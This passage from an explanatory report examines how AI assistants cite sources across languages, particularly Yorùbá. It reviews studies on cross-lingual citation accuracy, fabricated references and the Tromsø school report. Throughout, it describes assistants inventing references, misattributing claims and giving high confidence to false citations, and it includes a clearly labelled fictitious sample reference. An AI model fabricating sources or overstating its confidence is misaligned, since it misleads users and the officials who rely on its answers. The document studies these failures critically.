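Links provide some of this disclosure but leave gaps. Suzgun and colleagues told the chatbots to cite the sources they consulted, but 14% of the Hindi responses still contained no link. The Gemini models returned links through Google's developer interface as redirect addresses, which hide the destination until someone opens them. Kerche and colleagues could see only the pages GPT-4o mini cited, not the ones it retrieved.

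Readers also can't tell from an answer with no links whether the assistant searched. ChatGPT may have written its unsourced Twi responses without searching, or after a search whose results it didn't cite. GPT-5.4 mini, which Nguyen and colleagues could observe more closely, had not searched in the cases where it cited nothing. An assistant could say in one short sentence whether it had searched, so readers would know whether it had left out a source or had none to cite.

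Readers learn little from a link if they have to click it to find out what language the page is in. Labelling each link with its language would be one way to avoid this. Researchers also cannot tell from link counts whether a model favours English pages or just found more of them. Separating the two requires controlled tests that change only a document's language.

If a chatbot answers the question about Indian sailors in Hindi with only "10 to 12%", the reader gets a number that contradicts the BBC's Hindi service and can't see why. Adding that the figure comes from English-language shipping reports, and giving their date, would let the reader see that two sources disagree and decide which one fits the question.

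## Whether citations hold up when source and answer differ in language

Even if the assistant has found the Nigerian survey report and put the right page in the model's input, the model still has to state the English finding in Yorùbá and attach the citation to the sentence it supports.

Researchers often judge whether a source supports a statement with a test from *Measuring attribution in natural language generation models* (Rashkin and colleagues, 2023). A statement passes if someone who has read the source would agree that the statement is true according to it, even if the source is wrong.

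It is harder for people to judge whether a source supports an answer when the two are in different languages. Suppose a cited report gives the total fertility rate, and the Yorùbá answer repeats the digits but describes them as the number of children women have had so far. These quantities differ because many of those women will have more children. The link works and the digits match, but the report does not support the sentence. A reader has to know both languages and what the rate measures to notice the error. A reader who relies on machine translation may miss it if the translator translates the faulty phrase as "total fertility rate". The translator may also introduce errors that make a sound citation look false.

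Automatic checkers have similar trouble. Many are entailment classifiers, models that predict whether a statement follows from a passage. A checker for Yorùbá answers and English sources has to match meanings across the two languages, probably with few labelled training examples.

Research on this problem began with *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering* (Muller and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a dataset called XOR-AttriQA. The researchers collected human judgements of answers in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu from a system that retrieves passages in several languages and writes a short answer in the language of the question. In the worst case, about half of the answers that exactly matched the reference answer were not supported by any passage the system had retrieved. The system presumably produced these from stored knowledge. Muller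 and colleagues also found that models could detect unsupported answers accurately after training on a small number of judgements. The system is far weaker than today's assistants, but the results show why counting right answers is a poor way to judge whether citations support them.

### Changing only the language of the cited document

Retrieved passages in different languages usually differ in content too, so a comparison between them cannot isolate the effect of language. Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Nepotism*, kept the content fixed:

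1. They took 270 English questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each came with three or four relevant English passages on average.
2. OpenAI's o3 model wrote a short report on each question and cited passages sentence by sentence.
3. The researchers kept a sentence only if it cited a single passage, at least two of three other models picked that passage as the best support, and an entailment classifier found that the sentence followed from it. This left 792 statements.
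4. Google Translate put the passages into Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian, Spanish and Swahili.
5. Six open-weight models received the question, the passages and a statement followed by an opening bracket. Only the passage that the statement should cite was in another language. The researchers checked whether the most probable next token was that passage's number.

Citation accuracy for a language *ℓ* is the share of statements for which the model gets the number right, and the gap is the difference from English:

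accuracy(*ℓ*) = statements with the right number ÷ 792

gap(*ℓ*) = accuracy(*ℓ*) − accuracy(English)

The table gives citation accuracy in percent. Its last column comes from a follow-up experiment in which every passage was in Swahili.

| Model (billions of weights) | All passages in English | Cited passage in French | Cited passage in Swahili | All passages in Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (8) | 67.4 | 62.9 | 53.0 | 57.8 |
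| Qwen-3 (8) | 62.6 | 48.4 | 30.4 | 39.2 |
| Aya 23 (8) | 60.0 | 48.5 | 22.4 | 28.9 |
| Qwen-3 (14) | 83.0 | 76.0 | 54.7 | 62.8 |
| Gemma 3 (27) | 86.2 | 79.0 | 74.0 | 78.8 |
| Llama-3.3 (70) | 85.9 | 77.4 | 67.3 | 76.3 |

Every model did best when the cited passage was in English. Averaged over the six models, the gap was 8 points for Spanish, 9 for French, 18 for Bengali and 24 for Swahili. Llama-3.3 had a gap of 18.6 points in Swahili, so it lost the right citation for about 147 of the 792 statements. Official language support did not guarantee a small gap. Qwen-3 officially supports Swahili, yet the 14-billion-weight version fell from 83.0% to 54.7%. For all six models, the average gap was largest when the cited passage was in the middle of the input, between other passages.

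Ki and colleagues looked for the same pattern in how much each passage influences the model's output. They used a tool that hides sentences from the input and estimates how much each one raises the probability of the model's statement. The most influential sentence came from the cited passage more often when that passage was in English. So the language of a passage seems to affect both how much the model draws on it and which citation number the model prints.

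The task is narrower than what an assistant does. The models only chose which passages to cite for statements that o3 had written, from a handful that were all relevant. That makes the comparison well controlled, but the scores are not estimates of how often a real assistant's citations fail.

#### An irrelevant passage in English

Ki and colleagues then used 231 questions with Wikipedia passages. Each model saw one relevant passage and one on a related topic that did not answer the question. One question asked how long the Omo River is. The relevant passage, in Korean, gave its length as 760 kilometres, and the other, in English, described the river's tributaries. The paper reports that models cited the English passage.

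The stronger models rarely failed to cite the relevant passage. Llama-3.3 cited it 97.4% of the time when both the relevant and irrelevant passages were in English and 96.1% when the relevant one was in Swahili, a difference of three questions. Qwen-3 with 14 billion weights fell from 96.1% to 89.6%, and Aya fell from 73.6% to 56.7%, while Llama-3.1 rose from 94.4% to 97.4%. Four of the six models cited the relevant passage at least 86% of the time whatever its language. These figures do not support the claim in Ki and colleagues' introduction that language seems to have a stronger influence than relevance. The claim in their abstract, that models sometimes trade relevance for language, is more accurate.

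### How much of the gap is preference

Ki and colleagues call the gap a preference for English, which suggests that a model understands both passages and favours the English one. A model would also show a gap if it read Swahili badly or received a bad Swahili translation.

The experiment with every passage in Swahili helps to separate these explanations, because the model has no English passage to favour. Llama-3.3's score rose from 67.3% to 76.3%, which closed about half of its gap. The other half, nearly 10 points, must have another cause. In the other five models, between 61% and 83% of the Swahili gap remained. The remaining gap is better evidence that the models had trouble matching an English statement to a Swahili text, although Ki and colleagues take it as a sign that the preference for English persists.

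Translation could cause some of that trouble. Ki and colleagues offer several checks on this, of uneven strength:

- They correlated an automatic estimate of each translation's quality with whether the model cited it correctly, and found almost no relationship within any language. A noisy estimate would give the same result.
- They repeated the experiment with another translation model, TowerInstruct, and still found the highest accuracy in English. But Llama-3.3's average gap doubled, from 14 points to 29, and its accuracy on Arabic passages fell from 67.3% to 21.1%. Ki and colleagues describe the second translator as the stronger one. By their own quality estimates, its translations of the passages were worse in six of the eight languages, with by far the largest decline in Arabic. This check therefore suggests that translation quality matters a great deal.
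- They used questions and passages that people had written in the eight languages, and translated the cited passage into English for comparison. Every model then cited more accurately when the passage was in the language of the question. This removes machine translation from the non-English side, but moves it to the English side, where it could again explain which version did worse.
- They had Llama-3.3 write English reports from Chinese, Persian and Russian documents, once with all of them translated into English and once with one language left in the original. Citations fully supported 34.4% of sentences when everything was in English, 27.9% with the Chinese originals, 23.2% with the Russian ones and 13.3% with the Persian ones.

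The last check is the most persuasive because the English versions did better despite being machine translations, and because the model wrote its own sentences. Its weakness is that the automatic judge used for scoring may read Persian less well than English, in which case it would wrongly reject more citations to Persian documents.

Nobody appears to have checked whether the translated passages still supported the statements. Six English speakers rated how well a sample of 60 statements was supported, giving an average of 4.15 out of 5 to those that had passed the filters and 2.49 to those that had failed. These ratings validate the original English data but don't test the Swahili passages.

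#### When the question is in Swahili

The main experiment used English questions and statements. In a second experiment, Ki and colleagues translated the questions, and o3 wrote new reports in each language. Llama-3.3 then scored between 87.9% and 90.4% in Swahili, whether the cited passage and the others were in Swahili or English, so its large gap almost disappeared. This counts against both a fixed preference for English and the idea that this model can't read Swahili.

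In 28 of 48 cases across all models and languages, accuracy was highest when the cited passage was in the language of the question and the other passages were in English. Ki and colleagues conclude that models tend to favour the question's language, which fits the finding in *Where's Waldo?* about conflicting documents.

The case closest to a Yorùbá speaker's situation is a Swahili question with every passage in English. Here Llama-3.3 scored 90.4%, Gemma 3 83.6%, the larger Qwen-3 74.3% and Aya 35.8%. The choice of model evidently matters more than whether the source is in English. These scores can't be compared with those in the main table because the statements are different.

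### Evidence in twelve languages

Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, tested models that had to find documents before citing them. They used BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 hard English questions with a fixed collection of documents to search. Each question needs about six documents. GPT-5.4 translated these needed documents into eleven languages, including Yorùbá, Swahili, Wolof and Zulu, and one-twelfth of them stayed in English. In one version, the researchers spread the documents randomly across the twelve languages. In the other, all the documents for a question were in the same language.

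The table compares the English original with the scattered version for the strongest of the four main models and for GPT-OSS 120B. Both models used the same search tool. All figures are percentages, and a lower calibration error is better.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, English | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 12 languages | GPT-OSS 120B, English | GPT-OSS 120B, 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 64.7 | 48.8 | 38.1 | 14.6 |
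| Needed documents found | 72.8 | 59.8 | 48.2 | 29.9 |
| Calibration error | 11.9 | 17.0 | 42.5 | 57.8 |
| Answers with any citation | 88.1 | 79.6 | 60.6 | 43.9 |
| Citations that were to needed documents | 85.8 | 79.6 | 50.9 | 24.3 |
| Needed documents cited | 61.3 | 50.1 | 29.0 | 12.2 |

Both models did worse on every measure, although they searched more often. DeepSeek's results were lower still when all the documents for a question were in one language. It answered 42.3% of questions correctly, and 70.8% of its citations went to needed documents. Calibration error also rose, which means a model's stated confidence is a worse guide for users when its answers are less reliable.

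The citation rows measure only whether the model cited one of the documents that the benchmark lists as necessary. A model could therefore score well even if it cited a necessary document for a claim the document doesn't support.

#### With the right documents supplied

When Lu and colleagues skipped the search and put all the necessary documents in the input, most of the loss disappeared. GPT-OSS 120B answered 94.7% of the questions correctly from English documents, 89.5% from the scattered ones and 85.3% when each question's documents were in one language. For Qwen3.6, the figures were 93.9%, 90.0% and 89.2%. A smaller version of GPT-OSS lost the most, falling from 90.4% to 81.2% and 77.6%. Lu and colleagues did not run this test on DeepSeek.

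The gap between finding documents and reading them is clearest in Yorùbá. With Yorùbá documents, Qwen3.6 answered 5 of 69 questions when it had to search and 65 of 69 when it was given the documents. On the questions whose documents stayed in English, it answered 30 of 70 when it had to search and 65 of 70 when given the documents. This model apparently had little trouble reading Yorùbá but struggled to find Yorùbá documents with English queries. Weaker models had more trouble reading. The smaller GPT-OSS, for example, got only 75% right with Yorùbá documents supplied. Qwen3.6's lowest score with documents supplied was 74%, in Japanese, so the amount of text in a language does not fully explain the results.

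These figures may overstate how well models perform in Yorùbá. A language model translated the documents, and text written by a Yorùbá journalist could be harder for a model to read. But translation errors may have lowered the scores, since expert reviewers rated the accuracy of the Yorùbá translations at 4.12 out of 5, compared with 4.89 for Portuguese.

For the test with supplied documents, Lu and colleagues report answers but not citations. Their count of citation errors is a partial substitute. It covers answers that cited something but none of the necessary documents. With English documents, GPT-OSS 120B gave about 503 answers with citations. In 129 of these, the search had found no necessary document. In 97 of the remaining 374, or 26%, the model had found at least one necessary document but cited only others. In the scattered version, the share was 53% (104 of 196). It also rose for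 the other two models, from 26% to 36% for the smaller GPT-OSS and from 17% to 21% for Qwen3.6.

Citation itself therefore seems to get worse when the documents are in other languages, at least in the two GPT-OSS models. Lu and colleagues correctly emphasise that failed searches caused most of the errors. The search also found fewer of the necessary documents per question, which may explain part of the increase, because the model had fewer chances to cite one among the irrelevant English pages.

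All the main questions were in English, the reverse of the fertility example. In another test, Lu and colleagues supplied the documents and put the question and instructions into the documents' language. Accuracy fell again, from 85.3% to 79.9% for GPT-OSS 120B and from 77.6% to 71.7% for the smaller version. So someone who asks in Yorùbá about a Yorùbá document may get worse results than someone who asks about it in English.

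### News answers in fourteen languages

The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters put 30 news questions to the assistants, and their journalists evaluated 2,709 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, significant inaccuracies in 20% and serious sourcing problems in 31%. The sourcing problems included claims that the cited page did not contain, answers with no links, and claims attributed to a broadcaster with nothing to back up the attribution. A few links led to pages that did not exist.

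Gemini accounts for much of the 31%. It had serious sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, partly because 42% of them contained no link to a specific page. The combined rate for the other three assistants was about 18%.

In its announcement, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the EBU stressed that assistants misrepresent news whatever the language or territory. Problems did turn up everywhere, but the share of answers with serious sourcing problems ranged from 14% to 51% across the 23 sets of answers, one for each combination of broadcaster and language. With about 120 answers in a set, chance alone would move a typical result by roughly eight points either way, so most of that spread probably reflects real differences. These could come from the language, the broadcaster's website or how strict its journalists were. According to the full report,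 the study was not designed to compare languages, and the report does not name the sets with the lowest and highest shares.

The fourteen languages were Czech, Dutch, English, Finnish, French, Georgian, German, Italian, Lithuanian, Norwegian, Portuguese, Spanish, Swedish and Ukrainian. Georgian and Lithuanian are the smallest, with a few million speakers each, but both have far more text online than Twi. The study found problems across all these languages, but it included no African language, so it provides little evidence about whether Yorùbá or Twi speakers get worse citations than English speakers.

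Some results hint at a difference between languages. Answers in English were significantly more likely to include at least one link. The Georgian broadcaster reported that most answers relied on English-language summaries, even though each question asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own site where possible. That instruction limits what the study can show about citations across languages, because it steered assistants towards sources in the language of the question.

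The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion catalogue of errors, contains what looks like a clear case of misattribution across languages. The Lithuanian broadcaster asked how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs. Gemini answered that the tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to certain goods, "including fentanyl-related items", and cited the White House, but the White House page presented the tariffs as punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking. The page was real and relevant, and it contained the words "fentanyl" and "tariffs", so a quick look would probably not have exposed the error. Feedback from the journalists in the EBU and BBC study suggests that fully checking a single answer could take several hours.

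## Invented references to local-language works

The White House page in the Lithuanian example was real, so a reader could open it and find the mistake, which isn't possible when a model cites a work that doesn't exist. For the fertility question, an invented source would probably look Nigerian, because a good answer would cite a Nigerian agency's report.

### How a model composes a reference

Training text contains millions of references, and nearly all of them follow one of a few patterns, such as agency, year, title and city. A model therefore learns the form of a citation very well, even for subjects on which it has seen little text. Suppose it has no record of any report with Nigeria's 2023 fertility rate, and a user asks for the rate and a source in Yorùbá with search turned off. The process could go like this:

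1. The user wants a source, so text in the shape of a reference becomes a very probable continuation.
2. In the author's place, the likely names are those that often appear near Nigerian population figures. The National Population Commission, a real agency, is one. If the model were composing a reference to a book, a common Yorùbá surname could fill the same place.
3. The question mentions 2023, and reports tend to come out a year or so after a survey, so 2024 is a likely date.
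4. The title draws on everything so far: the country, the topic, the year, and stock words such as "survey" and "final report".
5. The city is Abuja, where the agency has its headquarters.

The result might be the following reference, which is fictitious:

> National Population Commission (2024). *Nigeria Household Fertility Survey 2023: Final Report*. Abuja.

The agency and the city are real, the date is plausible, and the title resembles those of official reports. Only the combination is false, and no step in the process checked it against a list of real reports.

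A reference that a model has only partly learned usually comes out wrong, because every part has to be right. Suppose a reference has five parts, and the model has a 99% chance of getting each one right because it has seen the work cited thousands of times. It will get all five right about 95% of the time (0.99⁵). If the chance is 70% per part, that falls to 17%, although most of the parts will still be correct. These numbers are invented, and the parts of a real reference are not independent, but the effect is general.

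*Les androïdes rêvent-ils de références fictives ?* (Las-Vergnas, 2023) gives much the same explanation. The most cited works in a well-covered field appear many times in a model's training data, so the model can reproduce them. In a thinly covered field, it is more likely to combine an author from one reference with part of a title from another, in a plausible format.

### How often it happens in English

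A test from September 2026 provides a baseline for English. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers and asked 26 models to supply the missing reference without searching the web. They then looked for every title the models gave in the scholarly indexes PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and checked possible matches by hand.

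Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a work that the team could not find in any index. Another 30.9% named a real paper with an identifier that led to it, and 12.0% gave a real title without a working identifier. The models declined in 1.7%. The title, identifier, journal, year and authors were all correct in 14.9% of responses.

The rate of invented references varied widely between models. Ministral 3B, a small model, invented 98.4% of its references. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2% of all requests, largely because it declined 52.1% of them. It invented 21.3% of the references it did give. The five models released in 2026 had a combined rate of 35.3%.

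The setting may have pushed these rates up. In 50 of the 69 passages, the removed reference was one the team had already identified as fabricated, so there may have been no real paper that fitted the gap well. On the other hand, English-language biomedicine is among the best-indexed literatures, and models are trained on far more of its references than on references to Nigerian government reports.

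The models also seem to compose references piece by piece. Among references to real papers with working identifiers, the journal was right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the author list only 51.7%. When the list was wrong, the first author was usually correct and the co-authors were invented. One model gave the exact title of a study of fat tissue around the heart, but with the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics. The models' titles bore little resemblance to the ones originally in those 50 passages, so the models were not simply repeating fabrications already in print.

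#### Less familiar topics

If models invent references because they have seen too little text, they should also invent more of them on less-covered topics within English. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o. For each of three disorders, the model wrote one general literature review and one on digital treatments. It invented 6% of the references on major depression (4 of 68), 28% of those on binge eating disorder (17 of 60) and 29% of those on body dysmorphic disorder (14 of 48), a preoccupation with imagined or slight flaws in one's appearance.

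References to real works were also less accurate for body dysmorphic disorder, with every detail correct in 29% of them, compared with 64% for depression.

This is decent evidence that scarcity matters even when the language stays the same, although each disorder had only two reviews and references within a review are not independent. The rates were also equal for binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder, even though binge eating disorder has a larger literature.

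The instructions probably contributed to the invented references. Linardon asked for at least 20 references per review, but only about a dozen trials of digital treatments for binge eating existed, compared with more than 100 for depression. The review of digital treatments for binge eating had the highest rate of invented references, 11 of 24. A review can cite other kinds of work, so 20 real references were possible, but asking a model for more sources than it has learned can lead it to make up the rest. Asking for ten Yorùbá books on a narrow subject may have the same effect.

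### The language of the question and the subject

In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, Alrajeh (2026) varied the language and the subject separately, as NaijaFacts did. The test had 60 questions about the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has a great deal of text about it online, and 60 about Saudi Arabia's more recent Personal Data Protection Law. Each question appeared in both Arabic and English.

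Some questions asked which article covers a subject, and others asked whether a particular article covers it. Another 18 questions per law were traps about provisions that do not exist. The models could always reply that there was no such article or that they were unsure, so they never had to guess.

The table shows percentages for the three models. A citation is false if the article doesn't exist, has been repealed, or doesn't answer the question.

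| Model | Correct, asked in English | Correct, asked in Arabic | Correct, GDPR | Correct, Saudi law | False citation, GDPR | False citation, Saudi law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super | 63 | 58 | 89 | 29 | 2 | 53 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 55 | 64 | 91 | 32 | 8 | 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76 | 65 | 93 | 46 | 0 | 42 |

Accuracy depended much more on which law a question was about than on the language it was asked in. When asked only for the right article, the models were correct 94 to 100% of the time on the GDPR and 7 to 40% on the Saudi law. Accuracy on the Saudi law stayed low when the questions were in English, and accuracy on the GDPR fell only slightly when they were in Arabic. The strongest models in NaijaFacts similarly lost far more accuracy when the country changed than when the language did.

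Alrajeh describes the results as invariant to language, but the data are too limited to show that. Limits on free accounts cut the collection to 372 of 720 planned responses, including only 55 from Gemini. Pooled across models, accuracy was about 62% in each language, but a real difference of ten points could go undetected with so few responses. Arabic also has plenty of text online, so the effect of language could be much larger in Yorùbá, which has little.

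Most of the false citations are misattributions, because they point to real articles. The Saudi law has only 43 articles, so a guessed low number nearly always matches a real one. The false citations given in response to trap questions are closer to invented sources. One trap question asked which article of the law sets the 72-hour deadline for reporting a data breach, but that deadline is in separate regulations. In 6 of 9 responses to questions of this kind, the model still cited an article of the law for the deadline. Across all the trap questions, models correctly answered that no provision existed 89% of the time for the GDPR but only 50% of the time for the Saudi law.

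The wrong answers also cited article numbers that would look normal in the Saudi law, much as a model might choose a Yorùbá surname for the author of an invented Yorùbá book. In 40% of the wrong citations on answerable Saudi questions, the article number was within three of the correct one. On trap questions about rights that the GDPR contains but the Saudi law does not, the models never used the GDPR's article number (0 of 15 cases).

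The models also had to state how confident they were, and they gave at least 0.8 out of 1 for 91% of the false citations. Asking a model "are you certain?" may therefore tell a user very little. All three models are free or open-weight, and Gemini ran with its reasoning turned off, so stronger systems may do better.

#### French and English references in 2023

In May 2023, Las-Vergnas asked the free version of ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, for French and English scholarly references on six topics. On average, 90% of the French references and 27% of the English ones were fictitious. On the topic of artificial intelligence, the figures were 60% and 0%.

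Both requests were in French and differed only in the language of the works they asked for, so the difference in results is more likely due to asking for French works than to asking in French. This fits the Saudi results. A Yorùbá speaker who asks for English works on malaria may get mostly real ones, while an English speaker who asks for Yorùbá works may not.

Las-Vergnas counted a reference as fictitious if Google Scholar did not list a work with that title and those authors, so some real French books may have been counted as fictitious. This cannot plausibly explain the whole gap between French and English. If the true rate had been 27% in both languages, Google Scholar would have had to miss about 86% of the real French works to produce a figure of 90%. The rates are out of date, since the model is long obsolete and Las-Vergnas already saw improvement in English by July 2023.

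In a separate exchange, he asked ChatGPT which of its French references were real, and it replied that all of them were fictitious. But one was Dominique Cardon's *La démocratie Internet*, which Seuil published in 2010. A model can invent books and can also label real ones as fictitious, so asking it to check its own list doesn't replace looking the references up.

### Incomplete citations in answers about Islam

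A real citation can still be hard to check. Hadiths, the reported sayings and deeds of the Prophet Muhammad, fill large collections such as Sahih al-Bukhari and Sahih Muslim. "Reported in Sahih Muslim" refers to a real book, but without a hadith number the reader has to search thousands of reports.

In *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (Akbar, Hussain and colleagues, 2026), people in Australia and the United Kingdom asked six assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, everyday religious questions. The answers often left out hadith numbers or referred to scholars without naming them, but possible invented citations were rare.

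That last finding is weaker than it sounds. Akbar and colleagues give labels such as "common" and "rare" but no counts, and they base their conclusions on five sets of five questions. Their category of possible invention contains references that looked authentic but gave too little information to trace. Inventions can go undetected when a hadith is cited without a number, because nobody can show that it is missing from a collection without reading the collection. The questions also covered widely discussed subjects such as honesty and charity, for which the same few hadiths appear many times in models' training data.

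Models do worse on harder questions. *Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering* (Ziani, 2026) describes earlier work on Islamic inheritance law in which some models, especially open-source ones, made up Qur'anic verses to support their rulings. The task probably explains part of the difference, since a model justifying a specific legal calculation needs a specific text and may not have learned one that fits.

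Ziani also trained a model to detect false answers about Islam. It classified 93.5% of them correctly, but it failed to flag an answer that credited the prophet Hūd with a prayer that the Qur'an attributes to another prophet, Shuʿayb. The quotation was real, so searching for its words alone would not have exposed the mistake.

Invented Qur'an verses and invented article numbers in laws are easy to disprove because they can be checked against a fixed, numbered text. An invented report is much harder to rule out because nobody has a complete list of everything that Nigerian ministries, universities and local publishers have issued.

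### A school report in Tromsø

Invented local references have already entered official documents. In February 2025 the Norwegian municipality of Tromsø put a proposal to close schools and nurseries out for public consultation, with a background report that included a chapter on research. PwC's *Evaluering av bruk av kunstig intelligens i Tromsø kommune* (2025), an outside review the municipality commissioned, confirmed that seven of the works cited in that chapter did not exist.

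The staff had used ChatGPT to summarise an existing text about school size, and then asked it for sources. Asking in that order almost guarantees unreliable references. ChatGPT could not know which sources the text's writer had relied on, so it could only supply works that would suit such a text.

The seven references list authors with ordinary Norwegian surnames, such as Hansen, Larsen and Berg, and real publishers, including Gyldendal, Universitetsforlaget and the university in Trondheim. One names NOVA, a real research institute, as the author of a study on nursery size. Another credits a book on quality in schools to Thomas Nordahl, a real professor of education. Utdanningsnytt's *The school scandal in Tromsø* (2025) quotes his reaction in translation: "I have never experienced being quoted on something I have never written".

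Several people had a chance to catch the invented references. According to PwC, someone asked in a comment on the working document whether AI had generated the sources, but nobody followed it up. Managers received the documents on a Friday, and staff presented them to the heads of schools and nurseries the following Monday. Teacher-education staff at the local university discovered the errors in late March, when they could not find the cited works while preparing a response to the consultation.

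They tipped off the press, including the local newspaper iTromsø. Its journalists describe their own checks in *Skolen min* (Giske, Skog and colleagues). They searched the web, the universities' publication portals, the library system BIBSYS, and Cristin, Norway's national register of research publications. They also phoned researchers named in the report, who confirmed that references and quotations were not genuine.

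Software meant to detect AI writing was less useful. It flagged 9 of the report's 18 references, including at least two that were not on PwC's list of seven, and the journalists considered it poor at Norwegian.

After months of appeals, the newspaper obtained the chat logs. Giske and colleagues report that the project leader had told ChatGPT not to quality-check the text and sources.

PwC concluded that the invented works did not affect the proposal, because the council had already decided in 2021 that it wanted fewer and larger schools. That may be true, but the municipality had asked residents to judge the proposal in a consultation, and the false references appeared to offer research on the point in dispute. Digi.no's *Kommunetopp må gå av etter KI-skandale i Tromsø* reports that the municipality halted the consultation and that the director of the department responsible left her post.

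### Why a failed search proves little

The checks in Tromsø worked because Norway has national catalogues and the supposed authors were easy to contact. The same searches would miss many real works in Yorùbá or Twi. A ministry may print a report without putting it online, or post a PDF that later disappears. A small publisher in Ibadan may not register DOIs, the permanent identifiers that most academic journals assign to their articles, for its books. A thesis may exist only on a university library's shelf. Because the Nigerian literature that *NaijaNLP* describes is undigitised, it is missing from both search results and training text.

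How much a failed search proves depends on how many real works the databases list. Let *f* be the share of a model's references that are invented, and *c* the share of real works that the databases cover. If no database lists an invented work, then

probability that a missing reference is invented = *f* ÷ (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *c*)).

If *f* is 35%, roughly the rate for the 2026 models in the biomedical test, and the databases cover 95% of real works, a reference missing from them has about a 92% chance of being invented. If they cover only 30%, the chance falls to 43%, so a missing reference is more likely to be real than invented. Both coverage figures are hypothetical. To measure coverage for Yorùbá, someone would have to take a list of real works, such as the holdings of a Nigerian university library, and look up each title in the databases.

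Poor database coverage would also distort studies of invented references. With the same 35% invention rate and 30% coverage of real works, a study that counted every missing work as invented would report a rate of about 80%. Part of any measured gap between English and Yorùbá could then come from the databases, just as thin Wikipedia articles made true Bengali claims look unsupported.

The true rate of invented references to Yorùbá works may be much higher than 35%. If it were 80%, a reference the search didn't find would have an 85% probability of being invented, even with 30% coverage. But that confidence would come almost entirely from knowing how often the model invents references, since the search would raise the probability by only five percentage points.

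Even the English test shows some of this effect. Topaz and colleagues used OpenAlex to find 548 real works outside biomedicine that a search of PubMed alone could have missed. They acknowledge that they may still have counted some real but unindexed works as fabricated.

Spelling also makes references harder to check. Topaz and colleagues considered a title a possible match only if it was at least 90% similar to an indexed one, ignoring capitals and punctuation. That rule is sensible for English, but Yorùbá uses accents and dots under letters, which writers and catalogues often leave out. By the same measure, "Ìtàn àwọn Yorùbá" ("History of the Yorùbá") and "Itan awon Yoruba" are only about 63% similar, so a checker applying the rule would reject a correct match. Translated titles and varying spellings of authors' names cause similar problems.

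#### Better evidence than an empty search

Some checks can show that a reference is false, which is stronger evidence than failing to find it. Linardon searched several databases, then checked the contents page of the journal issue that was supposed to contain the article. That page lists every article in the issue, so an article missing from it was not published there.

Checking identifiers can also expose invented references. Of the 33 DOIs that GPT-4o attached to invented works, 21 led to unrelated articles and the other 12 did not work. This check can't distinguish an invented local report from a genuine one if neither has a DOI.

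The best way to check the fictitious fertility survey would be to ask the National Population Commission whether it ran one. A supposed author can settle the matter, as Nordahl did, if the name belongs to an identifiable living person. An invented reference that gives only a common surname and an initial may not identify anyone to ask.

If teachers or editors assume that sources missing from Google Scholar are probably AI inventions, a student who cites a real Twi pamphlet may have to prove that it exists, which a student citing an English journal will not have to do. "Not found in these databases" is a fairer description than "fabricated" until someone has checked with the publisher, a library or the author.

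### Evidence for languages with less text

Arabic, French and Norwegian all have large Wikipedia editions, national libraries and plenty of text for training. The results for them show that local subject matter can lead a model to produce false citations even in a language it handles well, but they do not measure how often this happens in languages with less text, such as Yorùbá or Twi.

There is little direct evidence for languages with less online text. For *Currently Available GenAI-Powered Large Language Models and Low-Resource Languages* (2024), Chaka asked seven chatbots in March and April 2024 for a lesson plan in Yorùbá, isiZulu, Sesotho, Māori and Mi'kmaq, an Indigenous language of Canada. Only Claude and YouChat answered entirely in Yorùbá, while Copilot, ChatGPT and GroqChat answered the Yorùbá request in English. Much of what the chatbots wrote in the five languages was nonsense.

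The study did not ask for references, so it cannot show how often the chatbots invented them. Chaka also judged many of the answers through machine translation, which may have added some of the nonsense. Current models write far better Yorùbá than this, which could make invented references harder to notice, because readers are more likely to trust a source in a fluent answer than in one that makes no sense.

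How likely a model is to invent a reference in Yorùbá probably depends on what the user asks for. Nigeria's fertility rate comes from a survey series that thousands of English-language papers cite, so a model has a good chance of naming the real series, though it may give the wrong edition or year. An invented reference is more likely if the user asks for a Yorùbá-language book on the same subject. Few such books exist and the model's training data probably contains hardly any references to them, but the model can produce a correctly formatted citation just as easily.

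## Unverified claims spread by translation

A reader who distrusts an assistant's answer might look for a real Yorùbá page that gives the same fertility rate. That page may be an unchecked translation of the English text the assistant used, in which case it doesn't independently confirm the figure.

An invented example shows how a weak claim could gain credibility in this way:

1. An English-language blogger writes that, by one early estimate, Nigeria's fertility rate may have fallen to about 4 in 2023. Nobody checks this.
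2. Software translates the post into Yorùbá. The translation gives the rate as 4 and drops "may", "about" and the early estimate.
3. Someone publishes the translation on a website or in the Yorùbá Wikipedia, without a link to the original.
4. A search engine indexes the page, or a developer copies it into a training collection.
5. A user asks for the rate in Yorùbá. The assistant answers "4" and links to the Yorùbá page, which looks like a local source.
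6. Another writer relies on that answer, and the claim goes round again.

Nobody seems to have traced a single claim through the whole cycle. There is direct evidence that machine translation can change meanings and citations, that people publish unreviewed translations in small languages, and that such text ends up in training data. The loss of hedges in step 2, the search result in step 4, and all of steps 5 and 6 are plausible inferences.

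The harm comes from treating a copy as a second source. Agreement between independent sources is good evidence because two separate mistakes rarely produce the same number. By Bayes' rule,

odds after seeing the second page = odds before × *P*(same figure | figure is right) ÷ *P*(same figure | figure is wrong).

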